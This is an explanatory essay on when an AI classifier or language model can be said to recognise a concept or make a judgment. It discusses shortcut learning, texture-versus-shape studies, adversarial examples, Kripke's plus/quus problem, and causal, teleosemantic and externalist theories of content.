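# When an AI system can be said to recognise a concept or make a judgment, and why explanations of AI depend on the answer

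## What it means to say that a machine recognises something

People describe AI systems with verbs they first used for one another. They say that a phone recognises its owner's face, that an image program identifies dogs, or that a bank's software judges an applicant to be a high risk. Each of these statements is an attribution, meaning that it credits a system with recognising a concept or making a judgment. Some speakers mean such statements literally, while others use them as shorthand for "the program produced the output that its designers wanted". Philosophers have begun to ask what would make an attribution true, and the answer matters outside philosophy because people act on these outputs as if they were statements. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, a book on whether theories of meaning apply to AI, cite the case of Eric Loomis, whom an American judge sentenced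 to six years in prison partly because a program had rated him likely to reoffend.

### How a classifier works

A classifier is a trained system that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. A label is the word or number that people attach to the output, such as "dog" or 1. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) explains that each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the sum through a fixed function. For example, a unit with inputs 0.5 and 0.2 and weights 2 and −1 computes a sum of 0.8. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the unit passes on 0.8, which is its activation for this input. An image enters the network as a long list of pixel values, each layer's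 activations are the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer's activations are the output.

An onlooker can't tell from an activation alone what, if anything, it stands for. Cappelen and Dever imagine a woman named Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a program, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. The bank lets her watch the computation. She points to a unit in the middle of the network that has produced the number 13,483 and asks what that number means about her. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself and that the bank learns something only from the network as a whole. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 weighted connections, which is tiny compared with the networks now in use.

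Training sets the weights. Usually, people first collect inputs and label each one correctly. For SmartCredit, these are millions of old credit cases with the scores human assessors gave them. The network produces an output for each input, and a formula measures how far that output is from the label. If the label is 1 and the output is 0.3, the squared error is 0.49. An algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The output for the same input might now be 0.35 and the error about 0.42. The algorithm repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times.

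Nobody ever writes down what makes something a dog or a good borrower. The labels enter training only as numbers for the output to match. Cappelen and Dever point out that the same initial program, trained on different data, could have sorted people by political affiliation or favourite film.

A classifier with several labels commonly ends in a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It replaces each score z with e^z and divides by the sum of these terms. *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments and Functional Implementation in Kant's Perspective* (Seo, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that outputs 37 per cent for "dog" and 63 per cent for "cat"; raw scores of 0.67 and 1.20 would produce these figures. People read them as degrees of confidence, but the arithmetic guarantees only that they are positive and add up to 1.

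A language model consists of the same sort of units, but its task is to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In the main phase of training, the right answer is whichever token comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. For any stretch of text, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of them. In Seo's example, "breakfast" is the most probable continuation of "This morning I ate". To produce a whole passage, a program selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

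The form of a system's output affects how it sounds to say that the system recognises something. A classifier's output is a number until somebody labels it, whereas a language model's output is already in words, and a model that accepts images can print "There is a stop sign ahead". That sentence has the form of a judgment, but it would have the same form and ordinary English meaning whatever had produced it. Cappelen and Dever recall the monkey that happens to type a line of *Hamlet*, which is meaningful even though the monkey hasn't said anything. Fluent output may turn out to be evidence that a language model has concepts, but the meaning of the printed words cannot establish that it does.

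### The stop-sign detector

The simplest system in Cappelen and Dever's book is StopSignDetector, also imaginary, a neural network for self-driving cars that produces no words. It processes digital images from a car's camera. Its designers trained it on two sets of photographs, one of stop signs and one of other things. A small red light on the computer blinks when the network reaches a certain output state. The designers intended the light to blink when there is a stop sign ahead, and when it blinks, it is natural to say that the detector has recognised a stop sign.

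Now suppose the programmer decides that the light will now signal giraffes, but doesn't change the code. Cappelen and Dever ask whether the result is a very bad giraffe detector. It would be strange to call it one, since only the label has changed and the network responds to exactly the same photographs as before.

The label "stop sign", the category, the property and the concept are four different things. The label is an English expression, with counterparts in other languages. The category is the collection of all stop signs. The property is being a stop sign, the feature that puts an object in the category. Signs have that property whether or not any driver or computer responds to it. The concept is what a thinker uses to class things together and to reason about them. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, an encyclopedia article on the cognitive science of the subject, marks these differences typographically,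 with quotation marks for words, italics for properties and small capitals for concepts. The distinctions matter because two concepts can pick out the same thing. Babylonian astronomers had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star without realising that both were Venus. People also seem to have some concepts for which they have no word.

### What thinkers do with concepts

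Theorists disagree about what a concept is. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, list three main candidates: a representation in the mind, an ability, and an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. On the ability view, having the concept of a cat might simply mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Computer scientists often use the term more loosely. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), a paper on explaining the decisions of machine-learning models, applies it to units that people find meaningful, such as a group of pixels showing a texture or part of an object. The paper lists properties that these units should have but doesn't define the term precisely. Freiesleben also avoids defining it and works from two roles of concepts that he takes to be widely accepted: a concept applies to some objects and not to others,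 and someone who has learned it can perform certain tasks, as a child who has learned addition can solve new sums.

There is more agreement about what concepts do, and Shea's article summarises the main points. Concepts sort things into categories. They also recombine, so someone who uses concepts to think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. Philosophers call this requirement the generality constraint, and many, though not all, treat it as a condition of having concepts. Concepts also support inference. A person who learns that an animal is a whale can conclude that it is a mammal, and can store a new fact about whales for later use.

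Sorting alone is not enough for this. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, so their hearing sorts sounds into one category or the other. But, as Shea notes, a listener can do this without having any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought. Such a listener may lack the concept of /r/. Researchers who study animals often use a weaker standard, attributing a concept to an animal when its behaviour generalises across a category. A good classifier would meet that standard, which is one reason people who disagree about whether a machine "has the concept" are sometimes arguing about different things.

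### Four readings of one sentence

"The system recognises stop signs" can therefore mean several things. From the least demanding to the most, they are:

1. Sorting: the light blinks at photographs of stop signs and stays dark at others, with few errors.
2. Content: some state of the system, whether the blinking or an activation behind it, is about stop signs.
3. Inference: the system can use the concept of a stop sign in reasoning, for instance to get from "that is a stop sign" to "vehicles must halt here".
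4. Judgment: the system takes it to be so that this is a stop sign, and is thereby correct or incorrect.

In everyday use, recognising something means applying a concept to a case because the case falls under it. This sense is close to the judgment reading, but the tests engineers report usually measure sorting.

A machine can sort things correctly even if its outputs have no content, meaning that they aren't about anything. Cappelen and Dever explain what it means to be about something by comparing a sock with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Someone can wear or wash the sock, but only the sentence is about anything. A light that blinks when a stop sign is near might be more like the sock. Its blinking could be excellent evidence of the sign, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age, without being about stop signs.

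Even if the detector's light is about something, accurate sorting does not show what it is about. Freiesleben mentions a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Suppose that every photograph in the detector's pile of stop signs, and none in the other pile, shows a white line painted across the road. A network that responded to the line would sort the photographs perfectly, and if its state were about either the line or the sign, it would more plausibly be about the line. Seo describes another way a system could reach a right answer. A classifier with three labels might return "dog" only because it has ruled out "cat" and "car", with nothing inside it that corresponds to dogs. He offers this as a possible interpretation of such a system, not a measurement of one, but the possibility is enough to show that a correct label does not reveal how the system arrived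 at it. Theories of content differ on what would give a state its content.

Suppose the blinking really is about stop signs. The detector still cannot reason with that content. It has no other states about traffic, junctions or the law, so it cannot move from the presence of a stop sign to a duty to halt, or from a report that the council has removed the sign to the conclusion that there will be none ahead. Engineers could connect the light to the brakes, but this would give the state only one fixed effect, whereas a driver can use the same concept in open-ended ways. Cappelen and Dever ask whether a system could be capable of only one thought, or whether that ability must bring a wider range with it. Someone who accepts the second answer will say that the imagined detector has no content about stop signs, so the line between the content and inference readings is in dispute.

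A richer system could satisfy the inference reading without making a judgment about the photograph it is given. For example, the detector could be combined with a route planner that works through suppositions such as "if there is a stop sign at the next corner, the car must begin to brake forty metres before it". The planner would then use the concept to reason about a sign that may not exist. A person who wonders whether something is a stop sign, or supposes that it is, needs the concept as much as a person who judges that it is, but only the person who judges is committed to an answer. It is hard to say what would count as such a commitment in a machine. As Seo observes, people may read an output of 1 as "a dog is present in the image", as "there is a high probability that the image contains a dog" or in other ways, and they supply the reading whether or not the machine judges anything.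 Philosophers from Kant onwards have added further conditions on judgment.

A system can satisfy one of the four readings without satisfying all the less demanding ones. A driver in fog who mistakes a red advertisement for a stop sign has sorted badly, but has still made a judgment using the right concept. Shea distinguishes two senses in which a concept "picks out" things. The concept refers to some things, and a thinker uses it to categorise things, sometimes wrongly. A system that often sorts wrongly might therefore have content that an accurate sorter lacks.

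None of the readings mentions consciousness. Whether the detector has conscious experience is a separate question, which Cappelen and Dever set aside along with the older debate over whether a machine could have a mind in the full sense. The questions are not completely separate, because Shea defines concepts by their role in deliberate conscious thought. But he allows that the same representations may also occur in processing that is not conscious, and his conditions about recombination and inference can be applied to a system without knowing whether it has any experience.

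A request for an explanation can presuppose that a system made a judgment, as in "Why did the detector judge this to be a stop sign?" Someone who asks this wants to know what counted, for the system, in favour of taking the thing to be a stop sign. If the detector only sorts and judges nothing, the question has no answer, just as there is no answer to why a kettle decided to boil, although the boiling has a cause. We could still explain why the light blinked when the detector was shown this photograph, by citing pixels, weights and training data. In the case of Lucie's bank, Cappelen and Dever likewise conclude that unless SmartCredit has said that she is a high risk, there is no claim for anyone to justify to her.

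## Correct sorting and the property a classifier responds to

On the least demanding reading, a system recognises stop signs if it sorts photographs of them correctly. Engineers measure this by running the trained network on labelled photographs kept out of training and reporting its accuracy, which is the share of outputs that match the labels. On this reading, a high enough accuracy would seem to show that the network recognises stop signs. Accuracy can't show which rule the network follows, though, because any two rules that give the same answers on the test photographs get the same score.

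### Two rules and 1,000 photographs

Suppose people have labelled the 1,000 photographs in a test set according to whether each shows a stop sign. The rules "stop sign" and "red octagon" sort 990 of the photographs the same way and 10 differently. Six of the ten show stop signs that have faded to grey but still have legible letters, and four show red octagons that aren't stop signs, such as toys.

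A network that responded perfectly to red octagons would match 990 labels and score 99 per cent. A network that responded to stop signs, but failed on ten blurred photographs where the two rules agree, would get the same score. A third network might fail on five of the blurred photographs and five of the ten where the rules disagree. Its answers would match each rule on 990 photographs, so its score would not show which rule describes it better. An engineer would learn more by looking at which photographs each network got wrong.

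A score of 100 per cent rules out "red octagon", because the network must have sorted the ten disputed photographs correctly, but other rules could still match all 1,000 labels. If every stop sign in the set carries the English word, "sign with the word STOP" fits too, though it would fail in Quebec, where the signs read ARRÊT. If the test set had lacked the ten disputed photographs, both of the original rules would have scored 100 per cent.

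A larger test set has the same limitation. Any 20 photographs outside the test can be sorted into two groups in 1,048,576 ways, all compatible with a perfect test score. Most of these would be absurd, and nobody expects a trained network to follow them, but the score can't be the reason for ruling them out.

In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, a philosophical review of methods for finding concepts in neural networks, Räz (2022) points out that a set of instances doesn't fix a concept's meaning. The part of an image that shows a plane also shows a tube with wings, so the problem goes beyond untested photographs. Räz connects this point with W. V. Quine's argument that pointing at examples leaves open what a word refers to.

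### Snow and message headers

A shortcut is a feature that works on the data at hand but has little to do with the category people care about. A famous example is the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately made it bad by choosing 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

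The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's outputs, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each image had most influenced the output, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample is small, but more than a third of the students at first trusted a classifier that ignored the animals.

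In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, the shortcut was already in the data. They trained one text classifier on posts from online discussion groups about Christianity and atheism, and a second on the same posts after people had removed many features that would not carry over to other texts, such as message headers and authors' names. On further posts from the same groups, the first classifier scored 94.0 per cent and the second 88.6, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the first. But on web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would score 50 per cent, the first scored 57.3 per cent and the second 69.0.

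### Texture and shape

Researchers have also tested which properties image networks use when their training photographs have not been deliberately skewed. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 per cent of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1 per cent of those from ResNet-50, a widely used network. People and networks had both sorted nearly all of the ordinary photographs correctly, so accuracy on those photographs did not reveal the difference.

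The same paper shows that a classifier can do well using only local detail. One network received only patches of at most 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show how the parts of an object fit together. The right label was still among its top five for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, against 92.9 per cent for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a guide to the category. When the patch network was trained and tested on the repainted images, its figure fell to 10.0 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images gave the shape answer for 81 per cent of the conflicting pictures, so the reliance on texture came at least partly from the training data.

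Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute whether these networks relied mainly on texture. They object that the conflicting pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that the textures still contained some local shape. They also note that the human participants answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

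Their own experiment weakened one kind of information at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into squares and shuffling them, using a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter. Twenty people and 12 networks sorted versions of the same 800 photographs. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered photographs and the share of it that remained after each change. CLIP is a network trained to match images with text.

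| | Accuracy, unaltered | Kept with texture weakened | Kept with overall shape disrupted | Kept with local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP | 93.6% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

On the unaltered photographs, all four scores are within four points of one another. When local shape is disrupted, CLIP keeps about three quarters of its accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 keeps little more than a quarter. Some of that drop may come from the artificial edges between shuffled squares, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, but it can't be predicted from the scores in the first column. They also found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more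 on texture.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual way of scoring such tests. A network that gives the shape answer for 8 per cent of the pictures and the texture answer for 2 per cent gets the same shape score as one that gives them for 80 and 20 per cent. Their new test presents shape and texture in separate images and checks how high the right label ranks among all labels. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on the new test and 0.77 on the old one. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of larger networks, showed a preference for shape.

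*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still classify images mostly by texture, and that adding guidance from language during training makes them rely more on shape. Its test images also combine one category's shape with another's texture, so some objections to the original experiment may apply here too.

Multimodal models, which accept text as well as images, can also get an answer right without using the image much. In one experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), an image and a sentence gave slightly different values for the same quantity. The researchers calculated how much weight each model's answers gave to the image, with 1 meaning that they depended only on the image. The models' average weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49. Given how accurately each model read the image and the sentence separately,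 the ideal weights would have ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. A model with a weight of 0.01 would be right whenever the sentence was right, so we could learn almost nothing from its accuracy about how it used the image.

A second experiment in the same paper gave a more favourable result. Its images showed things in colours that conflicted with those language would suggest, and the models reported the colour in the image for 64 to 79 per cent of the clear images. The first experiment included small models such as Idefics3-8B, so the figures may not apply to the largest systems.

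### Adversarial examples and property S

People could name the rival property in each of these experiments: snow, headers, texture, the wording of a sentence. Cappelen and Dever argue that StopSignDetector may respond to something that nobody could name. Training adjusted the network until the light blinked for most photographs in one pile and few in the other. Most photographs in the first pile must therefore share some structural property, which Cappelen and Dever call S, that most in the second pile lack. S may be a relation among thousands of pixel values, too complicated for anyone to grasp or describe in any human language. S went together with stop signs in the two piles, but this does not show that it will in new photographs.

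They add that two networks trained on the same data can sort new photographs slightly differently. They take this to show that the networks detect different properties, which may be much less alike than the few differences in sorting suggest.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to change the output, give the argument some support. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a way to make them that resembles training in reverse. An attacker leaves the weights alone, works out how each pixel value affects the error, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. These small shifts add up across many inputs. If a unit has 10,000 inputs with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, shifting every input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, which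 is 1. In the paper's best-known example, which Freiesleben reproduces, noise too faint for people to notice changed the output for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon".

Cappelen and Dever point out that calling the second output a misclassification assumes something about what the system detects. If the network detects pandas, the noise caused an error. If it detects some other property that the noise removed, its response was correct, and the altered image revealed what it had been detecting. Engineers can still count "gibbon" as an error, in the sense that they wanted a different output, without taking a view on what the network detects.

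The argument has a problem if S is defined as whatever makes the light blink. The detector could then never be wrong about S, and saying that it detects S would mean only that its light blinks. The claim is informative if S is a pattern that exists in photographs independently of this network.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer evidence that such patterns exist. They attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", which strongly predict an image's label but can be destroyed by slight changes to the image. In one test, they altered pictures until a network put them in a different category, then labelled each picture with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A network trained on these pictures nevertheless did well on ordinary pictures with ordinary labels.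 It must have learned from patterns that the alterations had introduced, so these patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures and go with the right categories there. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as looking like noise to people, without recognisable edges or meaningful combinations of colour.

Other researchers have qualified this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with features that people can interpret, in which case S might be less alien than it sounds. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. A bug would show that the network's outputs don't always match whether a stop sign is present, but it would not reveal some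 other pattern in the world that the network had been tracking.

### Four kinds of feature

Freiesleben divides the features a classifier may use into four kinds. His example is a network that tells sweaters from shoes.

1. Definitional features, such as the shape that makes something a sweater.
2. Likely cues that people also use, such as pleats or shoelaces.
3. Likely cues that people don't use, such as a texture typical of sweaters.
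4. Spurious features, which go with the category only in a particular collection of data, such as a background colour.

The snow behind the wolves was a spurious cue, whereas the non-robust features that Ilyas and his colleagues describe are real cues that people don't use. Whether a cue is spurious depends partly on where the classifier will be used. For example, texture would be a poor way to identify animals but may come close to defining a ploughed field seen from the air.

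Freiesleben concludes that neural networks may use all four kinds. He thinks adversarial examples show that networks often fail to learn which features should outweigh others. For example, a panda's shape should count for more than a gibbon-like texture. Networks may also fail to learn which features are causes. He cites an attack on a lending model in which buying a bird could make an applicant eligible for a loan. People with more pets might be more likely to repay, but getting a pet doesn't make anyone more creditworthy.

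He also gives a reason to think that networks don't rely only on spurious features. Engineers routinely take a network trained for one task, adjust it with a little new data and use it for another. This would rarely work if the network had learned only the peculiarities of its original training data. That is some reason to expect that whatever StopSignDetector responds to also occurs in photographs outside the two piles, though it doesn't show that StopSignDetector responds to the property of being a stop sign.

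### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke raises a similar problem about people. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
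- x quus y = 5 otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. If she meant quus, the answer that accords with her past meaning is 5.

The sceptic asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, not just how an observer could tell which function she meant. She might say that she learned to add by counting, but he can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She might also say that plus is simpler, but Kripke replies that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about, which is what the sceptic doubts.

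According to the dispositional reply, what she meant is determined by how she would have answered if asked. She would have said 125, so she meant plus. Kripke objects that human dispositions cover only finitely many cases, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. This objection has less force when applied to an image classifier. There are finitely many possible images of a given size, and the weights fix an output for each, so there is a definite fact about which function the network computes.

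Kripke's objection about errors applies to people and classifiers alike. Even a complete list of a system's possible outputs wouldn't show which of them are mistakes. Some people are disposed to forget to carry when they add. If what they mean is whatever they are disposed to answer, they are correctly computing some other function rather than adding badly. In the same way, a network that outputs "gibbon" for a panda with added noise would be correctly applying a concept that covers gibbons and certain noisy pandas. In theories of content, this difficulty is called the disjunction problem.

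A defender could count only dispositions in good conditions and treat deliberate noise as a bad condition. But if the noise is bad because it makes the network give wrong answers about pandas, the defender has already assumed that the network's concept is panda. Kripke makes the same objection to appealing to ideal conditions for people. He also argues that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended. The designers' intentions would give a standard of error for StopSignDetector, but that standard would depend on more than how the network sorts photographs.

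### What wider testing settles

Wider testing can still show that a proposed description is false. To decide between "stop sign" and "red octagon", an engineer should collect more photographs like the ten on which the rules disagree. If the light keeps blinking at faded signs and stays dark at red octagonal toys, the network isn't following the rule "red octagon". Weakening one cue at a time can also show how much the outputs depend on that cue for a given kind of image.

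Testing can also support predictions about new cases. Cappelen and Dever doubt this because they hold that a correlation is reliable only if some causal structure sustains it, and that the causal link we know of runs from S to the light. Their view seems too strong when the test photographs are a random sample of those the car's camera will take. If the network sorts all 1,000 correctly, its error rate on such photographs is probably below 0.3 per cent, because a network with that error rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in the test (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05).

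The estimate holds only for photographs from the same source. The first newsgroup classifier lost more than 36 points when applied to web pages. Even without such a change, a sample can miss rare cases. If one photograph in 10,000 shows an unusual kind of stop sign, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none.

Someone deciding whether to install the detector may need only this kind of estimate and a list of the conditions in which the detector fails. She can use the detector's output as evidence of stop signs without knowing which property the network responds to. Attributing a concept to the detector is a stronger claim, because two rules that involve different concepts might agree on every photograph the camera will ever take, and so predict the same failures.

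## What fixes which concept an output stands for

If the detector's blinking stands for something, a theory of content should pick one concept out of the many that fit the network's behaviour, and it should allow for mistakes. A blink at a toy red octagon is a mistake if blinking means "stop sign", but correct if it means "stop sign or red octagonal toy". Philosophers have tried to settle such questions by asking what causes a state, what the state is for, how it is connected to people who already have the concept, and what an interpreter can learn from it.

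### Causes and look-alikes

On the simplest theory, a state means whatever reliably accompanies it, as smoke means fire. The American philosopher Fred Dretske made this idea precise in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). For Dretske, a light that blinks at stop signs carries the information that there is a stop sign only if the probability of a stop sign, given the blink and what the receiver already knows, is 1. If one blink in 100 comes from a toy, the probability is 0.99 and the light doesn't carry that information. It still carries the information that there is either a stop sign or a toy, if nothing else sets it off.

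Jerry Fodor used this result to raise the disjunction problem against Dretske. A state always correlates with the full list of its causes at least as well as with any one of them. If correlation fixes content, the content is the whole list, and the light can never be wrong. Lowering the required probability to 0.95 wouldn't help, because "stop sign or toy" would still correlate with the light better than "stop sign" does.

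Dretske replied that a state gets its content during a learning period, while a teacher corrects mistakes. After that, the state is false if it occurs without the thing it stands for. Fodor objected that nothing in a child's life marks the end of learning. He added that a look-alike absent from the lessons would have set off the state if it had appeared in them.

The objection about when learning ends matters little for a classifier like the detector, since engineers stop changing the weights on a known date. The point about look-alikes still applies. On the last day of training, a toy would have made the light blink, even if neither pile of photographs included one. A defender could answer that somebody would have labelled the toy "not a stop sign" and the algorithm would then have adjusted the weights until the toy no longer made the light blink. That may be so, but the label would have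 come from a person who already had the concept of a stop sign. The correction would help to fix the content only because of what that person had in mind.

Fodor's own solution compares what would happen if each causal link were broken. A horse on a dark night may make someone think "cow", but only because cows make her think "cow". If cows lost that effect, horses would lose it too. If she learned to recognise horses in the dark, cows would still make her think "cow". Her mistakes about horses therefore depend on her correct responses to cows, but not the reverse.

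Stop signs don't have this privileged position if the detector responds to red octagons. Changing the weights so that red octagons no longer set off the light would break the light's links to signs and toys at once, and neither link depends on the other. By Fodor's test, the light would mean "red octagon", and responding to the toy would not be a mistake. If the network responds to a pattern that nobody can name, as Cappelen and Dever suspect, the light would mean that pattern.

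### What the light is for

Teleosemantics, which bases content on function, explains error differently. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to. Cappelen and Dever explain the idea with cats, which have whiskers because whiskers helped their ancestors get through tight spaces. Similarly, cats can represent birds because ancestors that could do so ate better and left more offspring. When a state that has the function of indicating birds fails to do so, it misrepresents.

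Fodor argued that function doesn't single out one content either. A frog has an internal state that makes it snap its tongue at flies. If all the small, dark, flying things around its ancestors were flies, natural selection fits the contents "fly" and "small, dark, flying thing" equally well. Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the main versions of teleosemantics in the 1980s, looks at what uses the state. The frog's stomach benefits only if the tongue brings back food, and being small and dark doesn't make a thing nourishing, so on her approach the content has to do with food.

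Millikan's approach gives the everyday answer for the detector. Suppose that the light operates the brakes, whose job is to halt the car where traffic law requires it. Braking in response to a blink does that job only if there is a real stop sign. The blink therefore means "stop sign", even if the network responds to colour and shape, and a blink at a toy is an error. This answer depends on what engineers have connected to the light. A detector on a workbench whose output nothing and nobody uses would have no content of this kind.

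In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske later based a state's content on the function it acquires through learning. He held that a state acquires the function of indicating something when learning gives it control over behaviour because it indicates that thing. This account seems well suited to neural networks, but it gives a different answer from Millikan's when the training photographs contain a shortcut, such as the white line that accompanied every stop sign. Training may keep a state because it indicates the line. The state would then mean "white line" on Dretske's account, whereas on Millikan's it could still mean "stop sign" once the car was on the road.

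A further problem is that an artefact can get its function from several sources. Cappelen and Dever list the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the goals of people and machine taken together, but they don't choose among them. The formula that training minimises is another possible source.

These candidates can conflict. Suppose the designer wanted a detector of fixed signs, but the people who labelled the photographs also counted the STOP paddles that road workers hold up. A bus company licenses the detector to map junctions and renews the licence every year because the maps are good. One day the light blinks at a paddle halfway along a street.

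- If the training objective supplies the function, the network was supposed to match the labels, and the blink is correct.
- If the designer's purpose supplies it, the blink is an error, because a paddle isn't a fixed sign.
- If continued use supplies it, the blink means "junction" and is an error because there is no junction there.

Each answer has a problem. If the function is the training objective, the network is correct when it repeats the labellers' mistakes. If it is the designer's purpose, someone who has never seen the bus company's maps can decide what they show. Continued use looks most like natural selection, since useful software gets copied and useless software gets deleted, but a company may keep a program because it is cheap, regardless of what it detects. It seems better to say which function is meant than to look for a single correct one, because an engineer checking the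 training and a bus driver reading the map have good reasons to count different blinks as mistakes.

All these versions make content depend on history or use. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that comes into being by chance. Swampman has no evolutionary past, so on a theory based on natural selection his thoughts are about nothing, which Cappelen and Dever call an arguably bad result. The detector's equivalent would be a file of random numbers that happened to match its weights exactly. Denying that this file's outputs mean anything, at least until someone uses it in a car, is less odd than denying that Swampman's thoughts do.

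### Anchoring in labelled cases

Cappelen and Dever base their main proposal on externalism, the view that content depends partly on facts outside the system. They accept that the code of an ordinary program can explain what its output means. One short program, for example, prints "5009 is a prime number" after trying every whole number from 2 to 5008 and finding none that divides 5009, which is what makes 5009 prime. Nobody can find a similar explanation in SmartCredit's 150,000 weights, and Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to look for one there. They compare this to studying the threads of a banknote to learn why it is valuable, when its value comes from what people do with it.

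Their model is Kripke's theory of names in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from one speaker to the next. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he was a famous physicist. Kripke adds the condition that each person who picks up the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" because she likes the sound has started a new chain.

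No classifier has ever pointed at a stop sign and named it, or intended to use a word as others do. Cappelen and Dever reply that these conditions reflect how humans happen to acquire words. They keep the general pattern but replace the naming ceremony with training. On this view, the detector's light stands for stop signs because people sorted photographs by whether they showed stop signs, and a formula then scored the network on how well it matched their sorting. The detector therefore makes an error if it blinks at a toy, and a programmer can't change what the light stands for by later deciding that it signals giraffes.

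It is hard to say which property the labels anchored the network to. Cappelen and Dever consider two answers. It could be the property that all the cases with a given label share, or the property that the labeller intended to mark. They test these answers on a programmer called Pat, who labels thousands of old loan files for SmartCredit. Pat mistakenly marks three borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk although they repaid. The files marked "high risk" now share only a property such as "being high risk or being A, B or C", although Pat intended to mark high risk. If Pat also invents some borrowers to enlarge the collection, there is no fact about whether they would have repaid, so the most that their files can share with one another is that Pat thinks such people would be high risk.

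Even without mislabelled or invented cases, the first answer doesn't pick out a single property. In the photographs of huskies and wolves, for example, every picture labelled "wolf" also showed snow, so the training fits "snow" just as well as "wolf". The labeller's intention does pick out wolves, and it makes a snowy husky labelled "wolf" an error, as most people would expect. But then the intention, rather than the training, determines the concept.

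### "High risk" and the interpreter's knowledge

To choose between versions of their theory, Cappelen and Dever adapt a principle from Timothy Williamson's *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), that interpretation should maximise knowledge. Suppose Alex believes that faces reveal character. He looks at Bea and concludes, wrongly, that she has three particular traits. By coincidence, a stranger in New Zealand, Ceres, has all three. When Alex says "she", he is obviously talking about Bea. But if the best interpretation made as many of his beliefs true as possible, "she" would refer to Ceres, because three of his beliefs fit her and only one, that she is in front of him, fits Bea. Williamson's principle gives the right result because Alex can see that Bea is in front of him, so he knows one thing about her and nothing about Ceres.

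Williamson favours the interpretation that gives the most knowledge to the person being interpreted. Cappelen and Dever favour the one that gives the most knowledge to the interpreter, because people attribute contents to AI systems in order to learn from them. A driver on ordinary roads gains knowledge by reading the blink as "stop sign" if the detector is reliable there, but she gains no knowledge she could use by reading it as a pattern that no human can grasp.

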